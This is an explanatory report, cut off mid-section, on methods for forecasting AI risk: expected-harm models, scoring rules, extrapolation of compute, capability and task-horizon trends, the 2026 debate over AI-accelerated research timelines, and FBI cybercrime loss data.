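# Forecasting AI risk from trends: methods, evidence and the dispute over their use in policy

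## What a risk forecast adds to a capability forecast

Forecasting AI risk means estimating how likely AI systems are to cause harm, or help someone cause it, over a stated period, and how large the harm would be. It borrows from engineering, where analysts trace an accident back through its causes, and from forecasting tournaments, where people put probabilities on future events and a judge later grades their forecasts. Governments and AI companies want these estimates because they have to decide on safeguards before the harm shows up in statistics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped guide, calls this the "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed.

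Much of the available evidence concerns what AI systems can do. A capability forecast predicts what they will be able to do by some date, usually as a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. For example, it might predict that a model will solve 90% of a set of hacking problems by the end of next year. A risk forecast predicts the probability and size of harm, such as a 20% chance that AI-assisted ransomware will cost hospitals more than $1 billion next year. The hacking prediction can come true while the ransomware prediction fails. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a capability as a source of risk and a capability score as an input to a risk model, never its output.

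### The chain from capability to harm

A capability forecast covers only the first step towards harm, such as a company training a model that can write working attack code for newly published software flaws. A risk forecast also has to estimate how likely someone with bad intentions is to get access to that capability, through a public release, a leak or a way around the safeguards, and to think it worth using. It then has to estimate how many attacks they would attempt each year, how many would get past the defences, which may include a patch released the day before, and how much damage each success would do. For accidents, which need no hostile person, the forecast replaces the number of attempts with the number of occasions on which a system acts and could fail.

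How long the later links take is hard to predict. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The gaps have varied widely in the past. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The wait could be even shorter for misuse, since a single capable attacker can do damage before anyone else adopts the tool.

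Whether attackers adopt a new AI capability depends on factors that no benchmark measures. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, list lower costs, the ability to attack many victims in parallel, less need for expertise and a better chance of evading defences. They also point out that defenders can use the same capabilities to find and fix flaws first. We therefore cannot tell from a capability forecast alone whether harm will rise or fall.

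### Expected harm

Risk analysts compress the chain into a product. Over a year,

expected harm = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Access and intent affect risk by changing the number of attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this product as the core of a six-step method for turning benchmark scores into loss estimates.

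In an invented example, criminals attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. That makes 20 successes and an expected harm of $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts by half, to 1,500, and the success rate by half, to 3%, there are 45 successes and the expected harm is $225 million. The two 50% increases more than double the expected harm because the number of attempts is multiplied by the success rate.

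The $100 million is the baseline risk, the harm expected if attackers had no help from AI. The additional $125 million is the uplift, the harm caused by access to AI. "Uplift" can also mean an increase in people's success rate at a task, here from 2% to 3%. The size of the uplift depends on the baseline an analyst picks. Murray, Barrett and their co-authors start from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Bengio and colleagues define "marginal risk" as the increase over what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If an older model had already raised the total in this invented example to $215 million, the newest model would add $10 million of marginal risk, while the uplift from AI as a whole would be $125 million. A company defending the model's release could cite the first figure and a critic the second, and both would have calculated correctly. There is no obvious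 baseline for the risk from an AI system that escapes human control.

One problem with multiplying the averages of these factors is that attempts and success rates tend to rise together, since attackers turn to methods that work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two futures are equally likely: 1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate, or 2,000 attempts with a 4% success rate. Averaging each factor first gives 1,500 attempts at 3%, and the same $225 million as before. But the first future has 20 successes and the second has 80, so the true average is 50 successes, or $250 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out this connection.

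An average can also mislead because it doesn't show how widely the possible harms vary. Twenty $5 million frauds every year and a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a $100 billion disaster both have an expected harm of $100 million a year. The disaster is a tail risk, a rare and very damaging event, and a government would prepare for it quite differently from the frauds.

### When a better model changes nothing

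In the formula, a rise in any factor raises the total, but a new capability usually improves only one step within a factor, and a different step may be what limits that factor. Suppose the invented criminals make only 1,000 attempts a year because they can get only 1,000 fake websites, though they could write ten times as many emails by hand. A model that writes a million emails an hour would not increase the number of attempts. If its emails fool people no more often than the old ones did, expected harm stays at $100 million.

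Something like this may have happened with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract passwords or money. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and could write such messages. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda report that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back, though they allow that criminals may just have been slow to adopt the tools. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, which would mean that fluent prose was never much of an advantage.

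The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. A shock as large as Freenom's closure could hide a modest effect of AI, and counts of attacks do not measure the damage each one did. Bottlenecks also change over time, and by early 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting more evidence of AI in real cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine attack scenarios and estimated that the AI of the time raised the risk in seven of them.

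### Where the probabilities come from

Analysts usually start estimating a probability by choosing a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the new one that their frequency can be applied to it. If 40 of 2,000 recorded attacks on hospitals succeeded, an analyst may give the next attack on a hospital a 2% chance of success. Using attacks on businesses of all kinds might give 5% instead, and the data do not determine which class is right. For AI catastrophes, people dispute whether any suitable class exists.

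Past frequencies come from a world with weaker AI, so analysts also ask for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event has happened. For example, Murray and colleagues ask experts how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to develop a given type of malware, if a certain coding task is the hardest the model can solve. The coding task serves as a risk indicator, a measurable stand-in for a quantity nobody can observe directly.

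Getting an overall probability from a conditional risk forecast requires a capability forecast. Suppose the chance of a major attack next year is 30% if a model with a given capability appears and 5% if it does not, and the model has a 40% chance of appearing. The overall chance is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. Sarma and colleagues also favour conditional questions because an official given only an overall estimate, such as 20%, learns little about whether any particular action would change the risk.

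The same percentage can also reflect two kinds of uncertainty. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the difference with a die. Someone has seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is therefore at least 1/6, and it could be as high as 4/6 if all three hidden sides have stars. A best guess, assuming the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, is 1/3. Some of the uncertainty comes from the randomness of the roll, and the rest comes from not knowing what is on the hidden sides, which specialists call epistemic uncertainty. Looking at the hidden sides would replace the range with a single probability, but the outcome of the roll would still be random.

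Cyber intrusions are common enough to yield statistics, so methods that treat uncertainty as random variation often suit them. An AI catastrophe has no precedent, and most of the uncertainty about it comes from ignorance. Touzet and colleagues attribute some of this ignorance to the fact that developers fit a model's parts to data instead of designing them one by one, and so have no blueprint from which to predict its behaviour. A 2% forecast for an intrusion at a bank therefore rests on very different evidence from a 2% forecast for an unprecedented disaster.

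### Grading a forecast

A scoring rule grades a probability against what happened. The Brier score, which G. W. Brier published in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, is the squared gap between the forecast p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

An 80% forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it does not. Lower is better on both scores.

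Statisticians call both rules proper, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they think. If the true chance is q, a forecast of p has an average Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Prediction polls usually use proper rules such as Brier's (Atanasov 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*).

Errors in forecasts of rare events are hard to detect under both rules. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1% and the forecast is 0.1%. The average Brier penalty for the error is 0.009², or about 0.00008, which is negligible next to the scores on ordinary questions. The average logarithmic penalty is larger, about 0.014, because in the 1% of cases where the event happens, the forecaster's penalty is 6.9 instead of 4.6. Under either rule, it would still take a thousand or more independent questions of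 this kind to distinguish the error clearly from luck, and nobody has that many resolved questions about catastrophes.

When a forecast concerns an amount, such as total damage, the choice of scoring rule can reverse which forecaster scores better. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested language models as forecasters in simulated worlds. The more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (a correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy) but worse on matching questions about quantities at long horizons (−0.42), which were scored with a rule that grades the whole predicted range. When the researchers reduced forecasts of quantities to a yes or no at a single cut-off and applied the Brier score, the more capable models did better again. Their mistakes were in the upper tail, where errors matter most for forecasting risk.

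### Forecasts that never come due

Capability forecasts, such as predictions of next year's benchmark scores, resolve soon and often, while forecasts of catastrophe resolve rarely or never. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experts and practised forecasters 172 questions. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known outcomes, all of them short-term questions on subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. Accuracy on these questions is some evidence of skill, but Sarma and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to long-range questions about unprecedented events.

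Capability forecasts can also fail to resolve properly, so they differ less sharply from risk forecasts than it may seem. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and became an audit of the data. New versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale, test procedures changed, and a few sources supplied many of the observations. The test may therefore have changed by the time a forecast of "90% by 2027" comes due. Better record-keeping can reduce this problem, but it cannot supply outcomes for risk forecasts about events that have not happened.

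One proposed substitute, reciprocal scoring, needs no outcomes because it scores forecasters on how well they predict what other forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to this method or to an ordinary proper scoring rule, on questions with checkable answers, and found the two groups equally accurate. The result is encouraging, but outcomes could eventually reveal a shared mistake on those questions. On extinction, forecasters who shared a mistake would keep earning marks for it.

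Warnings are also hard to score because people may act on them. Suppose an agency gives a 30% chance of a serious attack on water systems, the operators fix their software, and no attack comes. The agency's Brier score is 0.09, while a sceptic who said 1% gets 0.0001, which is much better because lower scores are better. Yet the warning may have prevented the attack, or there may never have been much danger. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which discusses the same problem in election forecasts, concludes that separating such effects in real data is often impossible. The agency could have stated its claim properly as "30% if nobody fixes the software", but that forecast can't be scored once the operators fix it. Capability forecasts can have the opposite effect and help make themselves true. Moore's law, the prediction of steady growth in the power of computer chips, did this by becoming a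 target for the chip industry.

Some parts of a risk forecast can still be checked against outcomes. Yearly figures cover attempts, success rates and losses for common crimes such as fraud and ransomware, and Murray and colleagues note that flat figures would count against a model that predicted a tenfold rise in damage. Forecasters cannot make that check for an engineered pandemic. They can test only some of the steps leading to harm, such as how much AI helps a novice in a laboratory, and have to argue for the rest.

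## Trends in compute and capability, and how well they have been extrapolated

Capability is the part of a risk forecast with the most data. Developers release new models every few weeks, researchers test them, and forecasters fit a line through the results and extend it. Forecasters usually plot the logarithm of a quantity against the date, because exponential growth then appears as a straight line. They disagree mainly about which quantity to plot and how long the line will stay straight.

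### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer's computers carry out to train a model. It measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do, but models trained with more of it have consistently performed better, and some laws use it as a threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI fits a line of this form to the leading language models:

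log₁₀(compute) = a + b × date

An early fit in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* showed compute growing 4.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard dated 5 November, puts the slope b at 0.7 a year since 2020, which means compute has grown about fivefold a year (10^0.7 ≈ 5), doubling every 5.2 months.

Projecting the line takes a starting point and a range for the growth rate. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 for the yearly factor. The largest training run it knows of produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Two years of growth lead to July 2027:

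| Yearly growth | Growth over two years | Largest run in July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 4× (low end) | 4² = 16× | 0.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 5× (central) | 5² = 25× | 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 6× (high end) | 6² = 36× | 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

This band is too narrow because it allows only for error in measuring the past slope. It assumes that Grok 4 lay on the line, but the largest run at any time tends to lie above a line fitted through all the leading models. It also assumes that the slope won't change, but growth could slow. Training runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Without that factor, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. If run lengths had stopped growing at the start of this projection, the 2027 figure would be 0.64 × 10²⁸ FLOP,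 below the bottom of the band. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The top laboratories have outpaced that by taking a larger share of the world's supply, which Epoch AI points out they can't do indefinitely.

Secrecy also makes the trend line hard to check. The central projection passes 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in July 2026, but in mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Growth may have slowed, or companies may no longer disclose enough for outsiders to estimate it.

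### The cost of a given score

A second trend line shows the price of a fixed level of performance over time. The analyst picks a benchmark score, say 70%, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and plots the logarithm of that model's cost per question. A fall from $1 to 10 cents in a year would be a tenfold annual decline.

Cheaper hardware explains part of any such fall. Epoch AI calculates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, which alone would cut the cost of a fixed computation by a third each year. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The rest of the fall comes from developers getting the same score out of smaller or more efficient models.

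The cost of training the most advanced models has meanwhile been rising 3.5-fold a year. Both trends matter to risk forecasters, because the rising cost of training limits who can build the best model, while the falling cost of running models widens the group who can afford to run last year's best. Trends in the cost of reaching a chosen score can begin only once some model has reached it, so they help to forecast how a capability spreads but not when it first appears.

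### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A percentage score can't rise above 100, so no single benchmark supports a long trend line. Epoch AI's answer is to merge many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The underlying model resembles those that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores climb as capability passes the difficulty. Epoch AI estimates these numbers together from a large table of results. Models scored on both an old benchmark and a newer, harder one link the two, so Epoch can place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

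The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that feature improved by 6 points a year. Extending the slower trend for two years would have given a predicted gain of 12 points, but the actual gain was about 28. The faster trend fits the data well, but Epoch AI could choose the trend's starting date only after seeing the jump.

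The index's units are a convention, so a 14-point gain does not translate directly into jobs done or money lost. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

### Task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a more intuitive scale, the length of a task as measured by how long a human expert takes over it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The AI model then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning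 and cybersecurity. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can take this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task and k sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the t at which (t/h)^k equals 1/4. If k were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

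The horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, and the AI model usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

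The growth rate is the slope of the logarithm of h plotted against release date. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon rose 45-fold in 29 months, doubling every 5.3 months on average. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth shows no sign of slowing and because small changes in the data would greatly shift the predicted ceiling. These are sensible reasons not to forecast a ceiling, but they aren't evidence that there is none, since the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

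On 20 November 2026, METR staff extended the series to the latest public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The same models still fell short of people on work that calls for judgement rather than a checkable answer.

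Critics have focused on that gap. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample, and that the tasks are contrived because a program scores them, no other people are involved, and mistakes rarely have consequences. METR concedes much of the second point. It says that its contractors lack the background knowledge of someone already in the job, and that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

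The gap between the benchmark and real work would matter little to a forecaster if it were a constant factor, and METR did find similar exponential growth in other fields, at very different absolute levels. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the growth rate is wrong too. Using data that OpenAI released on its own staff's use of AI, Naam finds that the horizon for real tasks at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The data cover only four months at one company, but they come from work that people wanted done. If the difference in growth rates persists, the benchmark will become a steadily worse guide to what AI can do in practice.

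### What breaks a trend line

A benchmark saturates when models solve nearly all of it, after which it can't distinguish a good model from a better one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that nobody can forecast scores on the tests that will challenge later models, because nobody has written those tests yet. Time horizons were meant to avoid this problem, but measuring them requires some tasks that the model fails. By February 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. It put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 16 months of progress at the rate METR was then measuring. METR could not tell from this result whether the model was on the trend or far above it. It later labelled all measurements above 16 hours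 on that set of tasks unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks.

Changing the tasks used to measure progress can change the estimated trend. METR (2026) published a revised set of tasks in January and recalculated its trends. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days, which raised the estimated growth rate from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days. Over two years, the time horizon would grow 21-fold at the old post-2023 rate and 48-fold at the new one. That difference comes from how METR measured progress, and neither figure is obviously correct.

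A trend line can also bend because AI has begun to speed up AI research. The straight lines described above assume that developers improve their models at a steady pace. If the models do part of the research, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and the line curves upwards. For illustration, if the ECI starts out rising at 14 points a year and that pace doubles smoothly every year, the gain after two years is 61 points, compared with 28 on the straight line.

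The best evidence on this comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data, published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's overall judgement that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI. Staff polls suggested that people worked up to 12 times faster with the newest model, but METR treated these as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

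The estimate depends a good deal on which models it includes. Adding other companies' models reduces the acceleration to 1.4 times, according to Globaia. That figure could be nearer the truth if Anthropic was merely catching up after a slow 2025, or too low if rivals had tuned their earlier models to the tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by the old rate of progress. Only the unreleased models rule this out, and outsiders can't check that because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreement within METR's team. Some acceleration looks well supported, but its size is uncertain by a factor of two or more, and long-range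 forecasts are very sensitive to it.

### How the forecasts of 2022 turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers the clearest test of how well people foresaw all this. Its 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They included experts in each subject and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Four of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 concerned AI's results on tests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

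| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters had a logarithmic score of 3.8 and the experts 2.5, where lower is better. Both did worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.7. But four questions are a small sample, and they are not independent, because unexpectedly fast progress in language models contributed to all four outcomes.

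The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The forecasters therefore did not consistently underestimate technology, so a reader could not correct their forecasts by assuming that they did. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the experts' advantage on AI did not extend to forecasting in general. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to their views on the risk of extinction.

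Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which suggests a slight advantage over the "no change" algorithm but not over the trend algorithm. Many questions favored the algorithms because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that extending the trend would have predicted the olympiad result. But it suggests that forecasters should have a specific reason for expecting a trend to break.

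### The timelines of 2026

Many experts were still expecting a slowdown in spring 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The organisers asked how long METR's 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos.

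The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings. At the doubling times METR had published in January, 131 days for recent models and 196 days for the whole period, the horizon would reach eight hours between March and August 2027. Those rates are for the 50% horizon, but METR says the 80% trend is very similar. The median expert forecast therefore implied that progress would slow sharply. Progress may slow, but the 2022 tournament gives little reason to trust forecasts of this kind.

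On broader questions, the panel's forecasts moved slightly towards faster change. Members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

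The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has revised its dates far more. In April 2025 it published the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI automates its own development during 2027. That December it moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034 (The Independent, *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*). In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By April the group's dates were moving earlier again, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

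Then came METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November a probability below 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it as the point at which a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several extrapolations support the first date:

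| What they extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
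| Their full model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these methods draw on the same company's data over the same few months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates would move later. The February date is also weak because it comes from the small fraction of simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, in a model that had just failed to predict that estimate. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, to match the earlier evidence, the forecast moved later. The group looked for the source of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns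 against treating that outcome as the baseline.

Differences in definition explain little of the gap between this group's forecasts and the expert panel's. The group expects AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything decades sooner than the panel expects AI that meets its own definition, which is in most respects less demanding and adds only that the system be on sale at a reasonable cost. Some of the gap arises because the panel answered six months before METR's study came out. Most of it seems to come from disagreement about whether AI's contribution to AI research will keep growing, which one year of data from one laboratory can't settle.

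### From a capability line to harm

Even if the most aggressive extrapolation turned out to be exactly right, a forecaster could not infer from it how many people would be harmed, because it is based only on test scores and release dates. Other obstacles may still hold attackers back, and defenders can use the new models too, so damage could rise, stay flat or fall while the index gains 14 points a year.

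The newest points on the trend lines also describe systems that few people can use. The evidence for acceleration at Anthropic depends on unreleased models, which an outside criminal could get only through theft or a leak. For misuse, the relevant trend may be the capability of the best model an attacker can obtain and afford. How far that model trails the frontier depends on companies' release decisions and on falling prices. For accidents inside the laboratories, the unreleased models are the relevant ones. Estimating how either trend relates to damage requires data on harm over the same years, which is much scarcer than data on test scores.

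## Records of misuse and accidents

Crime statistics are the obvious place to look for data on harm, since criminals have had access to capable AI for several years and victims report their losses in dollars. The best-known series comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which has collected complaints about online crime, mostly from Americans, since 2000. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

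| Year | Reported losses | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

### Projecting the losses

Between 2022 and 2025 the average yearly growth factor was

(20.9 / 10.3)^(1/3) ≈ 1.27

or about 27% a year. If that continues, Americans will report losses of about $26 billion for 2026 and $42 billion for 2028. A forecaster who started the trend in 2020 would get 38% a year and $55 billion for 2028.

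Either figure might work as a forecast of what people will report to the FBI, but not as a forecast of AI risk. Reported losses grew by 57% a year in the two years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and by 27% a year in the three years after it. Growth probably slowed because other causes outweighed any effect of AI, not because chatbots reduced crime. Cryptocurrency figured in $11.4 billion of the 2025 losses, and the FBI credits a single operation against cryptocurrency investment scams with preventing more than $500 million in losses since 2024. To isolate the effect of AI, we would need to know what Americans would have lost in 2025 without it, which nobody can observe.

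The series also depends on how many victims complain. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) cites an estimate by the centre's head that only 10% to 12% of American victims reported their crimes in 2016. If that share had risen from 10% to 20% between 2022 and 2025, reported losses would have doubled with no change in crime. The total also doesn't show which part of the expected-harm formula is changing. In 2024 the number of complaints fell from about 880,000 to 860,000 while losses rose by a third, according to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025), so the average loss per complaint rose. Most failed attempts are never reported to the FBI.

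### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI first labeled complaints that mention AI in its 2025 figures, so there is only one year of data and no trend can be drawn from it. It counted 22,364 of these complaints, 2% of the total. Losses came to $893 million, 4% of losses from all complaints, and investment scams accounted for $632 million of that.

The $893 million could understate or overstate uplift. A victim who spends months chatting with an invented investor may never learn that a model wrote the messages. The FBI suspects that this is common, because investment scams of all kinds cost victims $8.6 billion. The figure could also be too high, because the label requires only that a complaint refer to AI, and a criminal who used a cloned voice might have got the money without it.

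The figures are weakest for the attacks that most worry governments. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and none reported a loss. Even the $32 million total for all ransomware leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no amount.

Scaling up the reported figures does not solve these problems. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans actually lost $148 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are 7.1 times the FBI's, and they show the same 26% growth since 2024 as the FBI's data. A fixed multiplier assumes that the reporting rate never changes and that victims of AI fraud report their losses as often as other victims.

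### The global estimate

Modelling AI-assisted cybercrime requires a baseline estimate of what cybercrime costs worldwide. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 existing estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. The highest, $22.5 trillion, came from a 2018 RAND study that modelled potential rather than actual losses. One of its models treated all assets, including cornfields, as exposed to cyberattack.

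Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That is about 24 times the amount victims reported to the FBI in 2025. The estimate has three parts.

The first is losses and repair costs for businesses and public bodies. In a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, 16% of those had suffered actual harm, and the worst incident had cost the harmed businesses £8,260 on average. Spread over all businesses, that is

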